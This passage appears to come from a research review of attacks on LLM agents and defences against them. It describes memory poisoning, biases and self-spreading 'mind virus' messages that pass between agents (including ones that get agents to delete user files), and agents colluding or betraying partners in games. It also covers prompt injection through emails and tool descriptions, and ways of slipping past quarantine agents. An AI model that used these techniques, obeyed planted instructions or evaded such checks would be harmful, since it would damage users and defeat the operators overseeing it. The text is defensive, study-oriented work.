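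| C | The Station's ground-floor rooms are closed for painting | The Harbour's marketing agency, 20 March | 20 April |
| D | The Station is unsuitable for this traveller | The assistant, from A, B and C, 21 March | No date |

A, B and C were all true when the assistant saved them, and D was a sensible conclusion. The Station has since repaired its lift and reopened its rooms. B and C have expired, but D remains because the assistant wrote it as a lasting fact. *Graph-Based Personalized Memory for LLM Agents* (2026) describes the same problem in user profiles, where a claim may stay active after the system has removed the interaction that supported it.

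If a conclusion needs all its supporting entries, it should expire as soon as one of them does. This rule would fix this case, because D would have expired on 9 April. Trust can work the same way. *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (2026) caps the trust in an entry according to its source and keeps the cap when the information passes through intermediaries. If the traveller has a trust score of 0.9, the guest 0.6 and the marketing agency 0.2, D gets at most 0.2, however confidently the assistant worded it.

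Both rules depend on knowing which entries led to D. *MemLineage* (2026) estimates how much each earlier entry influenced a new one and records only those above a threshold as its parents. Many weak influences could therefore go unrecorded. If the threshold is 0.05 and forty notes each have a weight of 0.025, the new entry has no recorded parents, even though the notes together fully account for it. An operator can distrust any entry without recorded parents, but this causes more false alarms.

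Making notes expire makes slow accumulation harder even when nobody detects it. In the earlier log-odds example, the recommendation starts with a 6% chance and each note adds 0.25 to the log-odds. Suppose a promoter gets one note into memory every week. If the notes never expire, the recommendation is practically certain after a year. If they last 90 days, at most thirteen are active at once and the chance levels off at about 62%. If they last 30 days, it levels off at about 18%.

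The same rule would delete an old but correct note about a nut allergy. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) describes a gentler version, in which trust in an entry declines with age, but this also favours whatever an attacker planted most recently. People's preferences do change, and *CAPTURE* (2026) concludes that no fixed rule about recency or provenance can separate real changes from poisoning.

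Rollback returns the memory to an earlier version. *ChronoMem* (2026) lets a user roll back the whole memory with a plain request to undo something. Going back to 20 March would remove D, but also everything the assistant has learned since, such as the traveller's new address. A selective repair would delete D, correct anything the assistant had based on it, and keep A. This is difficult because copies of one entry may survive in summaries, search indexes and shared stores, according to *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026).

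*Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey published in June, found that only 27 of 435 works offered any form of rollback and that none reported how well recovery worked after corruption. A month later, Chen and colleagues measured recovery in *MemSecBench* by asking agents to clean up memories that an attack had reached, across 24 combinations of agent software, memory system and model. The agents removed or neutralised the harmful content in 86.3% of cases, but they did so without losing any required good memory in only 56.1%.

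Labels that record each entry's source make the clean-up easier. *memorywire* (2026) tested seven recovery procedures, and deleting everything from untrusted sources worked best. It failed when an attacker's instruction was inside an otherwise true entry from a trusted source, because deleting the instruction also deleted the fact. The system's recovery tool sets such entries aside for a person to review.

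## Influence that spreads between agents

An agent's saved notes can preserve a wrong belief for weeks. In a multi-agent system, the belief can also reach other agents within minutes, because one agent's output becomes another's input. Suppose a team of agents now does the travel assistant's job. The first summarises guest reviews, others add prices and locations, and the last recommends a hotel. If the summary is slightly biased towards the Harbour, the later agents are unlikely to correct it, because they never read the reviews.

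### What happens to a slight bias along a chain

Let b₀ be the bias in the first message, measured as the log-odds it would add to a reader's choice, and let k be the share of the bias that each agent passes on. After n hand-offs the bias is

bₙ = kⁿ · b₀.

If the choice between the hotels is otherwise even and b₀ is 0.4, the first reader picks the Harbour 60% of the time. After five hand-offs, the result depends almost entirely on k.

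| What each agent does | k | Bias after five hand-offs | Chance of recommending the Harbour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats the bias | 1 | 0.40 | 60% |
| Dilutes it | 0.5 | 0.01 | 50.3% |
| Reinforces it | 1.5 | 3.04 | 95% |

An agent dilutes the bias when it adds balanced information of its own and reinforces it when it drops a qualification. In Kwon's tests, memory products dropped a qualification when they recorded a remark about Alice's promotion as fact.

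A bias can also grow when it reaches an agent by several routes. If three agents read the same summary and each repeats its view to a fourth, the fourth may count one source as three. The biases then add up, much as wording cues do within one prompt, and a total of 1.2 in log-odds gives the Harbour a 77% chance.

### A favourite number passed down a chain

Weckbecker, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *Thought Virus*, tested whether a preference can spread through messages that never mention it. They connected six copies of Qwen2.5-7B in a chain and told the first in its system prompt that it loved a certain three-digit number. A user message also told it to make sure everyone mentioned the number with enthusiasm. Each agent answered the message it received and wrote a new one for the next agent.

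Some numbers make a model favour a particular animal, for reasons that researchers still dispute. For example, 613 makes Qwen favour lions. To find these numbers, Weckbecker and colleagues tried every number from 000 to 999 on a single agent and kept the ten with the strongest effect for each of ten animals. After each conversation, they asked every agent 200 times for its favourite animal. They discarded conversations in which an agent had named the target animal, which were fewer than 1% of the total.

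Talking about any number changed the answers, so the researchers also ran the experiment with ten random numbers. The table shows how many times more often agents named the target animal after talking about linked numbers than after talking about random ones, averaged over the ten linked numbers.

| Animal | 1st agent (biased) | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | 6th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lion | 20.2 | 6.3 | 5.0 | 3.3 | 2.0 | 2.1 |
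| Chimpanzee | 217.3 | 6.7 | 3.8 | 1.4 | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| Panda | 6.3 | 1.7 | 1.4 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| Elephant | 1.5 | 1.7 | 1.4 | 1.2 | 1.1 | 1.2 |

The bias weakened as it passed along the chain of agents. At the sixth agent, the difference from random numbers was statistically significant for only three of the ten animals. For lions, the effect, measured in log-odds, kept roughly three quarters of its strength at each hand-off (k ≈ 0.75).

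The answers counted in these ratios are rare. With the strongest number, the first agent named the lion 1,386 times as often as a model with no instructions, and the sixth agent named it 9.4 times as often. Since no rate can exceed 100%, the model with no instructions named the lion in at most 0.07% of its answers, and the sixth agent in at most 0.7%.

The effect on truthfulness was smaller still. Three agents in a chain talked about numbers chosen because they made Qwen more or less truthful, then answered 684 multiple-choice questions about common misconceptions. The third agent got 73.8% right after the "deceitful" numbers and 74.2% right after the "truthful" ones, a difference of about three questions. That difference is statistically significant, but Qwen scored 78.7% with an ordinary system prompt and no conversation, so most of the loss came from talking about numbers at all. Weckbecker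 and colleagues call the effect modest. The subtitle of *Thought Virus* was changed from "viral misalignment" to "subliminal biases" in the version listed by ICML.

The link between a number and an animal is specific to each model, so an agent running on a different model could repeat 613 without coming to prefer lions. The researchers argue that the attack would evade filters and paraphrasing, but their experiment included no filter or separate paraphraser. Each agent wrote its own message, so the bias did survive some rewording. A filter that searched for mentions of lions would find none, although a careful reviewer might notice how often the agents mentioned 613.

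### Where the biased agent sits

Researchers have disagreed about whether dense networks, in which each agent reads many others, spread errors more or less than sparse ones. Weckbecker and colleagues cite the same earlier study for both views. In *Corrupting Ties* (November 2026), Chataigner, Arzaghi and colleagues tested this by arranging five copies of one model in five different networks. The agents made predictions such as whether a person earned more than $50,000. The researchers replaced some agents' answers with "yes" for every man and "no" for every woman, each with an openly sexist reason, and counted how many later decisions changed.

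The table gives results for Qwen3-8B, the model that adopted the bias most clearly.

| Network | Agents with replaced answers | Later decisions that changed |
|---|---|---|
| Chain | The first | About 25% at the second agent |
| Chain | The second | 32% at the third agent |
| Star | The central agent | About 27% among the outer agents |
| Star | One to three outer agents | Almost none at the centre |
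| Star | All four outer agents | About 13.5% at the centre |
| Everyone reads everyone | Four of the five | 12% on average |

An agent in a chain reads only its predecessor, so it has nothing to compare with a biased message. An agent in the densest network has already made its own decision when it reads four others. The star network is vulnerable at its centre because every other agent reads the central one. *Emergence of Preferential Attachment and Glass-Ceiling Effects in Autonomous Networks of LLMs* (2026) reports a similar pattern for false claims, which spread faster and further from central agents, while those from agents at the edge often did not spread.

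Models can change their decisions without becoming more biased. In chains, Gemma-4-26B changed many decisions but tended to move away from the sexist answers. Qwen3-8B, when given random answers instead of biased ones, often changed its decisions but in no consistent direction.

The later messages matter more for cumulative attacks than the first one, which any filter should catch. In a ring of five agents, the first agent also made the final decision. It changed that decision in about 14% of cases when the biased answer came directly from its neighbour, but in 28% when another agent had restated it on the way. Chataigner and colleagues suggest that the explicit version is easier to recognise and resist. In the reasons it gave for switching to the biased answer, Qwen would dismiss a woman's education or investment income as insufficient evidence, although it had accepted the same evidence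 before. Sometimes it explicitly rejected judging by gender and still reversed its decision. A reviewer could approve such a message without noticing anything wrong.

*Belief Cascades Drive Persuasion in LLM Agent Networks* (2026) reports on 4,400 simulated discussions among 18 to 42 agents, one or two of which had the job of persuading the rest. A lone persuader moved 22% to 52% of agents in the densest network and 69% to 83% in the sparser ones. But when a rival argued the other side, the first persuader did better in the dense network than in the sparse ones, so dense networks are not always safer. Agents that nobody had told to persuade also passed on some influence when they repeated a persuader's views. They rarely mentioned in their posts that their own views had changed, so an operator who read only the posts would have missed much of the movement.

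### How many biased agents it takes

Berjawi, Fenza and Khatoun (2026), in *Bias Amplification in Multi-Agent Network*, varied the number of biased agents in a group of fifty. All fifty ran on the same small model, which the paper calls Llama 3.2-8B. The agents discussed four policies for ten rounds, each reading all the others' opinions and reasons every round. Opinions ranged from −2 to +2, and an agent could move by at most one point per round. The biased agents always held +2, while the neutral ones started between −1 and +1.

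The table shows how far the neutral agents moved, on average, towards the biased position. The last row is for a classical formula that simulates opinions by averaging numbers.

| Topic | No biased agents | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety regulation | 0.02 | 0.25 | 0.68 | 1.20 | 1.46 | 1.49 |
| Vaccine mandates | 0.66 | 1.01 | 1.55 | 1.60 | 1.72 | 1.89 |
| Stricter immigration policy | 0.78 | 1.15 | 1.51 | 1.88 | 1.79 | 1.91 |
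| Climate action | 0.77 | 0.61 | 1.05 | 1.51 | 1.62 | 1.92 |
| Averaging formula | −0.05 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.47 |

The biased agents' effect is easiest to isolate on AI safety regulation, because the neutral agents hardly moved without them. On the other three topics, the neutral agents drifted towards the biased position even when no biased agents were present, presumably because the model already leaned that way. The biased agents argued only in the direction of this lean, so the experiment can't show whether a minority could push the model against it.

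Berjawi and colleagues conclude that discussion in words makes agents more susceptible to a minority than the classical formula predicts. However, this depends on how stubborn the formula assumes people to be. It sets an agent's next opinion to

λ · (its initial opinion) + (1 − λ) · (the average of the others' opinions),

and the researchers set λ to 0.5 for neutral agents, which permanently ties them to where they began. With λ at zero and ten biased agents, 39 of the 49 others that each neutral agent reads are neutral. The average shift after ten rounds would then be 2 · (1 − (39/49)¹⁰), or about 1.80, which is more than the language model moved on AI safety. The experiment shows that a persistent minority can move this model a long way, but not that language amplifies its influence.

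The neutral agents' wording also moved toward that of the biased agents, often more than their opinions did. Someone reading only the text would therefore overestimate how much the group agreed. The silent shifts in the persuasion study could lead a reader to make the opposite mistake.

### Ideas that ask to be passed on

In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) studied open advocacy. They define a mind virus as an idea or goal that leads an agent to spread it to others. To find effective ones, they had a language model rewrite candidate texts over several generations and kept those that spread best.

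In the first experiment, one agent tried to spread an idea to five others working on a shared coding project. An agent counted as infected if its final memory file clearly promoted the idea. A call for AI supremacy spread among agents running on DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.5 32B and Gemini 3 Flash, but not among those running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5.4. Harmless ideas, such as a love of whales, spread more widely. When the first agent could reach only one other, which then had to convince the rest, few ideas spread.

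The second experiment tested longer chains. In each meeting, two agents exchanged messages and then lost their conversation history, so an idea could carry over only in files. Many ideas kept spreading for ten meetings, but their content changed. A message promoting American dominance turned into a remark about the agents' dependence on Linux servers. Texts that included instructions to copy them word for word changed much less.

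The researchers also built messages that asked agents to carry out an action, from posting an advertisement to deleting a user's files. An agent that had saved such a message in the file that loads into its system prompt infected the next agent 55% of the time. The rate was 17% when the agent had saved the message elsewhere, mostly because it did not try to pass the message on. If a share p of contacts leads to infection, the number of infected agents keeps growing only when each one meets more than 1/p others, so at 55% two meetings each would be enough. The results again differed by model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused to spread these messages and Gemini 3.1 Pro nearly always resisted, but GPT-5.4 was about as susceptible as Claude Haiku 4.5.

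Most of the successful texts shared a peculiar style, with talk of resonance, consciousness, protocols and networks of "nodes". To test whether this style helped them spread, Papadopoulos and colleagues removed it while trying to preserve the message. As a control, they rewrote the texts but kept some of the style. Both kinds of rewriting reduced the spread among coding agents, but removing the style typically reduced it more, especially for harmful ideas. The style is not essential, since some texts developed without it also spread well. It was about as common in newly written texts as in those that had survived selection, so it seems to come mainly from how language models write about spreading ideas.

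The researchers then examined the activations of two open models, Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-32B. They subtracted the average activations for plain texts from those for texts in the peculiar style, and added the resulting direction to the model's activations while it was running. This made the model contact other agents more often. The researchers are cautious about this result because the stylised texts may also have contained stronger appeals to spread the idea. If so, the direction might represent those appeals, and the experiment would provide little evidence about the style.

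A short warning about self-spreading ideas in an agent's system prompt stopped the action messages completely. The researchers then made more than 150 attempts to develop new messages that would get past the warning on Claude Haiku 4.5, but none spread beyond the first agent. The warning works because these messages must contain a request to pass them on. A biased hotel summary contains no such request, so the warning would probably not help against it.

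### Reinforcing an agent's own traits

Chang, Luss and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Misalignment Contagion by Steering with Implicit Traits*, propose a defence that does not require recognising a bad message. They studied three-player games such as the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by betraying the others but all do better if they cooperate. In each of five rounds, the players exchanged short messages and then chose whether to cooperate. The messages could look harmless on their own. In one recorded game, a player agreed to another's suggestion to cooperate and then betrayed that player.

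The researchers measured twelve traits before and after each game, using up to 1,000 yes-or-no questions per trait. They scored each trait as the share of answers that matched it. They tracked an ordinary player, whose system prompt described it only as a competitive game player, in games with two similar players and in games with one benevolent and one malicious player.

Llama-3.3-70B and DeepSeek-V3.2 became more antisocial, and more so with a malicious player present. Llama's psychopathy score rose by 17 percentage points among similar players and by 35 in the mixed group, so roughly half of the larger increase came from the game itself. By contrast, scores for most antisocial traits fell in Qwen2.5-72B, and gpt-oss-120b changed little.

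Repeating the system prompt before every turn to counter the drift often made it worse. Chang and colleagues' method also repeats the prompt, but adds a statement that reflects one of the agent's good traits, for example that it is important to treat other people with kindness and respect. They use traits on which the agent scores above 85% before the game. The table shows the changes in percentage points in the mixed games.

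| Model and trait | No defence | System prompt repeated | System prompt and traits repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B, agreeableness | −32 | −46 | −6 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, psychopathy | +35 | +46 | +1 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, ends justify means | +31 | +37 | +20 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, agreeableness | −15 | −29 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, Machiavellianism | +25 | +38 | −2 |

By the researchers' criteria, the method did better than repeating the system prompt alone in 33 of 40 cases. Some antisocial shifts remained, such as Llama's greater tendency to let the ends justify the means. The method needs no access to a model's internals, so an operator could use it through an API.

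The comparison with the repeated system prompt is not very surprising, because a prompt that only tells an agent to be competitive will probably make it more competitive each time it appears. Repeating an instruction to recommend hotels impartially might work much better.

Another problem is that the reminders come from the same set of statements the researchers later used to test the agents. An agent that has just read several times that it believes in kindness may agree with similar statements without behaving any differently. In three of the four models, agents with the trait reminders won more games than those with only the repeated prompt, but a count of how often agents betrayed others would be better evidence.

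For the hotel team, the equivalent would be to remind the last agent, before each turn, that it values fairness. This might keep it from adopting another agent's enthusiasm for the Harbour, but it would not restore the facts about the Station that the first agent left out.

### Clean messages, open advocacy and real networks

The experiments differ in how easily a reviewer could have stopped the influence by reading one message at a time.

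| Study | What the agents send one another | Would a message pass inspection alone? |
|---|---|---|
| Weckbecker and colleagues | Enthusiasm for a number | Yes, though it might look odd |
| Chang and colleagues | Short remarks during a game | Usually, because the harm is in the moves |
| Chataigner and colleagues | A sexist verdict, then other agents' reasons | The first would not, but later ones often might |
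| Berjawi and colleagues | Arguments for one side of a policy | Probably, as ordinary opinion |
| *Belief Cascades Drive Persuasion in LLM Agent Networks* | Posts by open persuaders, and reposts | Probably, as ordinary opinion |
| Papadopoulos and colleagues | Appeals to adopt an idea and spread it | Not if the reviewer knows to look for such appeals |

The strongest effects mostly came from open advocacy or explicit bias, while the messages with the best-hidden content had the weakest effects. But those weak effects came from a model with 7 billion parameters and a search limited to three-digit numbers, so a more thorough attacker might produce stronger ones.

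All these networks are simpler than deployed ones. Nearly every experiment used copies of a single model, which makes it easier for a bias tied to that model to spread. Companies often give agents different jobs, tools and models, whereas most of these agents shared one task or had nothing to do but talk. In the chains that Papadopoulos and colleagues tested, having a task hindered the spread, because infected agents carried on with their coding work and didn't pass the message on. Agents were also more suspicious when their instructions described the other agent as a contact from a social network.

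An attacker may not need the influence to spread, because in many current teams of coding agents, compromising one agent already gives access to the machine they share. Spreading becomes useful when several other agents separate outsiders from the agent with the valuable permissions.

Papadopoulos and colleagues also looked for mind viruses on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. Among about 700,000 posts, they found roughly 2,000 that were attempts to start one, not counting one large spam campaign. They found no clear case of an idea spreading from agent to agent to agent. In the most prominent attempt, seven accounts that posted at the same regular pace wrote most of the messages. A few other agents joined in, but they soon stopped after the seven did.

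## Keeping untrusted input in quarantine

Most of the defences so far try to recognise a bad input or a bad pattern of inputs, but a slightly biased hotel summary may contain nothing they can detect. Quarantine avoids this problem because the operator assumes that any outside text could mislead a model and limits what that text can affect.

In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, the software developer Simon Willison (2025) gives a filter that catches 99% of attacks a failing grade in security, because attackers will look for the other 1%. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of getting through, an attacker who makes a hundred attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

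Quarantine takes two main forms. An operator can have a model without tools read the untrusted text, so that the model with tools never reads it. An operator can also hold new material until it has been checked, before it enters an agent's memory or a context that several agents share. Neither form stops a user from splitting a harmful task into innocent requests, because the system is supposed to obey the user.

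### One model plans and another reads

The two-model pattern comes from *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023), which describes a personal assistant that handles email. A privileged model takes the user's requests and can use tools, for instance to send or delete messages. A quarantined model reads untrusted text and has no tools. An ordinary program, the controller, runs the tools and passes material between the models.

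Suppose the user asks for a summary of their latest email.

1. The privileged model asks the controller to fetch the email and store it in a variable called VAR1.
2. The controller fetches the email but gives the privileged model only the variable's name.
3. The privileged model asks for a summary of VAR1.
4. The controller gives the text of the email to the quarantined model and stores the summary as VAR2.
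5. The privileged model asks the controller to display VAR2, and the user reads the summary.

If the email contains an instruction to delete the whole inbox, the quarantined model may try to follow it but has no tool for deleting anything. The privileged model, which has that tool, never receives the instruction. The same protection applies if one email contains twenty stacked wording cues or if forty emails each have a slight influence, so at worst they can spoil the summary.

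A corrupted summary could still do damage by persuading the user to paste private information into a website. The pattern also assumes that the user's messages are safe, which fails if someone tricks the user into copying in untrusted text. A single programming mistake that lets raw text reach the privileged model removes the protection. Willison called the solution "pretty bad", mainly because it makes assistants harder to build and less pleasant to use.

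### Labels that follow the data

The pattern also has a flaw that Willison missed. Suppose the user asks the assistant to send Bob a document, and Bob's address is in some meeting notes. The privileged model makes the right plan, but the quarantined model has to find the address. A sentence hidden in the notes could make it return an attacker's address instead. The assistant would then follow the plan exactly and send the document to the wrong person.

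Researchers at Google DeepMind described this flaw in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025) and introduced CaMeL, a system to address it. CaMeL's privileged model writes its whole plan as a short program in a restricted form of Python before any model reads untrusted text. An interpreter, also ordinary software, runs the program and labels every value. The labels record where a value came from and who may read it, as Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues explain in *CaMeLoT* (2026).

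Willison illustrates this with a request to find Bob's address in the user's last email and remind him about tomorrow's meeting.

| Step | Who carries it out | Label on the result |
|---|---|---|
| Write the plan and the reminder | The privileged model | Trusted, because only the user's request influenced it |
| Fetch the last email | The interpreter, using a tool | Untrusted, because an outsider may have written it |
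| Find Bob's address in the email | The quarantined model | Untrusted, because it comes from the email |
| Send the reminder to that address | The interpreter, if the rule for sending allows it | No new value |

The rule for sending might require a recipient the user has already approved. If the address meets this rule, the interpreter sends the reminder. Otherwise, it stops before sending and asks the user.

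In *CaMeLoT*, a value that depends on several others gets the least trusted label among them. This helps against cumulative attacks, because a recommendation based on forty notes becomes untrusted if even one of them is untrusted, however little that note influenced it. But almost everything an assistant learns from outside ends up untrusted, so a strict rule also blocks many actions the user wants.

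### How many tasks CaMeL completes

Researchers usually test such systems on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 ordinary tasks involving email, banking, workplace chat and travel, into which they can insert attackers' instructions. According to *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (2026), CaMeL's headline result is that it completed 77% of tasks with provable security, while an undefended agent completed 84%.

Losses were much larger in later tests. *SecureClaw* (2026) and *Kairos* (2026), which each propose a rival defence, tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, and *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) tested it on 48 tasks.

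| Test of CaMeL | Attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Original headline result | Provable security | 77% (84% undefended) |
| *SecureClaw* | 0 of 629 | 29.9% |
| *Kairos*, one of three agent models | 0.4% (28.3% undefended) | 40.4% (87.0% undefended) |
| *The LLMbda Calculus*, rules switched on | | 37.5% |

The tests used different models and adaptations of the software, so the original and later results are not directly comparable. But the rules seem to account for much of the loss, because in *The LLMbda Calculus*, CaMeL completed about twice as many tasks with its rules switched off as with them on.

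When a defence blocks an action, the user can still approve it, so the task need not fail. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) argue in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* that this makes the usual comparison between defended and undefended agents unfair. The defended agent is allowed no human approvals, while the undefended agent takes important actions that real products would ask a person to approve. Kolluri and colleagues therefore count approvals as well as completed tasks. They also built Prudentia, an agent that takes the rules into account when planning. At best, it needed about half as many approvals on AgentDojo as FIDES, an earlier system of the same kind.

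One of its methods is to ask the user to vouch for a piece of data. If an email lists ten things to do, the user can vouch for the email once instead of approving ten actions. This saves effort, but it removes the untrusted label because the email looked fine to a person. A user who read forty true guest notes would probably vouch for them too.

### Extending CaMeL to teams of agents

A team of agents can lose CaMeL's protection even if every agent runs it. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (October 2026) asked such a team to summarise information about job applicants and send the summary to a colleague on Slack. The applicant database contained a planted instruction to email the information to an outsider. The agent that read the database and the agent in charge both ignored the instruction. But the agent in charge then put the summary into its message to a third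 agent, which sends notifications. That agent treated the whole message as its user's instructions and sent the email.

Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering, and prove that it is possible in any hierarchy of agents that can put one tool's results into another agent's instructions. Their solution, multi-CaMeL, splits each message into instructions and labelled data. The instructions can't contain anything that came from a tool, and the receiving agent's planner can't read the data.

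They tested this on a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, with 949 attacks on each model.

| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL on each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average, including Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 12.9% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

The attacks were fixed in advance, and the newer models hardly needed protection against them. Attackers who adapt to a model do better, and a guarantee that doesn't depend on the model's resistance is more useful against them. The researchers ran CaMeL without any rules about data, so the test measured whether attackers could change the agents' plans, not whether rules would stop wrong values.

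On a separate benchmark of industrial maintenance tasks, putting CaMeL on each agent lowered task success by an average of 21.6 percentage points, or 13.4 for the two strongest models. Multi-CaMeL lowered it by another 3.2 points on average, or 0.85 for those two. Most failures occurred because the agents had to commit to a plan before reading any data, when some of what a task requires only becomes clear during the work.

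*CaMeLoT* checks the whole plan before the first step runs. An operator could require an assistant to get approval before isolating a computer from the network. CaMeL would detect a missing approval only when it reached that step, perhaps after hours of work. *CaMeLoT* finds a path through the plan that breaks the rule and returns the plan to the planner for repair. It may reject some safe plans because it also checks paths that would never occur in practice.

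### How much an answer can carry

The protection depends heavily on what the quarantined model may pass back. An answer with n permitted values carries at most log₂ n bits. If the quarantined model labels each email as a complaint, a question, an invoice or something else, it passes on at most two bits per email. Two bits are too few to encode an instruction or a new address, and the controller can check that the answer is one of the four values.

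Willison's original pattern let the privileged model read such categories. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (2025) extends this to a list of permitted data types, which includes multiple choice but never free text. Willison also describes a design in which a separate agent reads each file and reports only whether it is relevant.

A free-text summary can carry far more. If a summary has twenty sentences and each could have any of ten equally accurate wordings, the choice of wording alone can carry about 66 bits. The woodland story that Boix-Adsera and Tessler used to change models' answers has the same proportions. A summary can also mention the Harbour's breakfast first and the Station's new lift last, and any model that reads it may pick up that emphasis along with the facts.

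However, the number of bits limits only how much the answer can express, and a single bit can settle the decision. If the permitted answers are "Harbour" and "Station", the one bit that the quarantined model passes on is the recommendation. The quarantined model can also pass on up to 80 bits in total if it rates each of the forty guest notes on a four-point scale. Narrow answers keep the notes' wording from the privileged model, but if that model averages the ratings, it will still favour the Harbour, because the promoter chose the notes.

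### The two-model defence compared with others

*ORBIT* (Hagag, Anderson and colleagues, September 2026) compares four defences for teams of agents. The first adds security advice to the system prompt. The second is a monitor that checks each action alone, and the third is a guardian that also uses earlier actions as context. In the fourth, the two-model defence, a quarantined model summarises tool results. The table gives attack success rates when a central agent directs the others.

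| Defence | Harmful browser tasks | Requests for malware | One compromised coding agent | Two colluding coding agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36% | 11.2% | 72% | 30% |
| System prompt | 7% | 0% | 64% | 40% |
| Monitor | 10% | 0% | 12% | 30% |
| Guardian | 9% | 0% | 12% | 34% |
| Two models | 9% | 8.8% | 48% | 24% |

The two-model defence worked about as well as the others on browser tasks, but it was much weaker than the monitor when an agent was compromised. Hagag and colleagues do not mark the two-model defence's drop from 72% to 48% as statistically significant. No defence had a clear effect on collusion, probably because each colluding agent's actions can look harmless on their own.

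This test is hard for quarantine and in some ways unsuitable. The pattern protects a trustworthy planner from untrusted text. In the first two columns, the user makes the harmful request, and in the other two an agent inside the team already works for the attacker. The comparison left out instructions planted in documents or web pages, the problem Willison designed the pattern for. The quarantined model's free-text summaries can also carry wording and emphasis to the agents that act on them.

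The summaries left out details that the coding agents needed, so the agents solved 9.2 percentage points fewer problems even when nobody was attacking. The monitor wrongly blocked at least one action in 28% of harmless tasks, but the agents usually recovered by trying again.

### Routing content by its trust label

Quarantine also needs a reliable way to tell which text is untrusted. This is fairly easy with email, since the assistant can treat every incoming message as untrusted. It is harder on a hotel's web page, where the hotel's code runs alongside code from advertisers. WebMCP, a draft web standard, lets a page offer tools to visiting agents, but an advertiser's script can offer them in the same way as the hotel's script.

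*WebMCP-Phalanx* (Lee, Chang and colleagues, August 2026) proposes a system in which the browser gives each tool's creator a credential that other scripts cannot forge. The system then labels the tool green, yellow or red, according to its origin and behaviour. Green content goes straight to a privileged agent. Suspicious content goes first to a quarantine agent without tools, which checks it for hidden instructions and forwards it if it finds none.

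The researchers tried 80 attacks through tools' descriptions and 80 through the results that tools returned.

| Defence | Successful attacks in descriptions | Successful attacks in results |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69 of 80 | 42 of 80 |
| Labels only | 71 of 80 | 38 of 80 |
| Labels, and fixed rules that strip out text | 25 of 80 | 2 of 80 |
| Labels, and a quarantine agent that reads the text | 0 of 80 | 2 of 80 |

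Labels alone had almost no effect, because the advertiser's script obtained a valid credential for its own tool. With the quarantine agent, the system completed 56 of 80 tasks when attacked through descriptions and 61 of 80 when not attacked, a difference that is not statistically significant. The undefended agent completed 66 under attack, apparently because the malicious tools had names that suited the task and led it through more of the steps.

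An attacker who knew the quarantine agent's instructions and could retry got 15 of 16 descriptions past it, usually after one rewrite. The attacker moved the suggestion into the tool's name, and the privileged agent used the tool before the check had finished. Lee and colleagues recommend delaying all use of a tool until the system has checked everything the agent can read about it.

The quarantine agent works partly as a content filter. Once it approves a text, the privileged agent reads it in full. A hotel description made up of true but carefully chosen facts would pass the filter. Willison's stricter pattern would keep that description away from the planner.

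### Holding new material before it enters memory

*WebMCP-Phalanx* is also the closest measured example of a holding area, because its quarantine agent checks tool results before they enter the privileged agent's working memory. Another of its experiments shows why checking them first matters. A tool on one page returned a false claim about a bank transfer, and the agent then moved to another page. Removing the tool lowered the attack's success rate only from 80% to 70%, because the claim was still in the conversation history. When the system also withdrew the labels of everything the tool had returned, the rate fell to zero.

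A holding area for long-term memory would work over a longer period. The travel assistant would save each new note but not use it in recommendations until an independent source confirmed it or a person released it. The delay would let a reviewer compare a batch of notes, which isn't possible when each note is checked as it is written. If a marketing agency supplies one harmless compliment a week, a reviewer who clears the holding area every 90 days will find about thirteen from the same source, whereas a weekly review will find only one.

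The longer wait makes the memory less useful. The note about the Station's broken lift was valid from 9 March to 9 April, so a 30-day hold would release it one day before it expired. An operator could let the assistant mention such short-lived facts immediately, along with their source, and hold back only general conclusions such as "guests prefer the Harbour".

The test for release can also fail. A-MemGuard is a defence that compares memories with one another, and *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks on agents, notes that it depends on a reliable consensus among them. Forty compliments from one promoter could easily create a false consensus. Provenance helps more here, because under a rule that requires confirmation from two unconnected sources, all forty compliments would count as one source.

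### Protecting actions and protecting judgement

A two-model system can prevent untrusted text from adding actions to a plan and, with labels and rules, from supplying dangerous values. But the system can still draw the wrong conclusion from what it reads. Qu, Xu and colleagues made this distinction in *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (May 2026). They say CaMeL fully protects an agent's instructions and data flows but doesn't protect its judgement at all.

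One example is an agent that reviews scientific papers. A submitted paper says that leading experts widely regard it as the best work in its field. This claim sways the agent, which writes an overly favourable review. The agent has used only permitted tools and sent the review to the right person, so rules about its actions would not stop it.

Qu and colleagues define the missing property as follows. Let q be the user's request, d the material that the agent has to read, and J(q, d) its decision. Let δ be an addition that does not change the correct answer, such as the boast in the paper. The agent's judgement is protected if, for every such addition,

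J(q, d ⊕ δ) = J(q, d),

where ⊕ means that someone has inserted δ into the material. The researchers know of no method that guarantees this. An agent can't review a paper without some model reading it, so the system cannot simply isolate the paper from the judgement.

Model hypnosis would violate this definition, because its cues are irrelevant to the question. But each of the forty guest notes is relevant to the choice of hotel, so an agent could recommend the Harbour because of them and still satisfy the definition.

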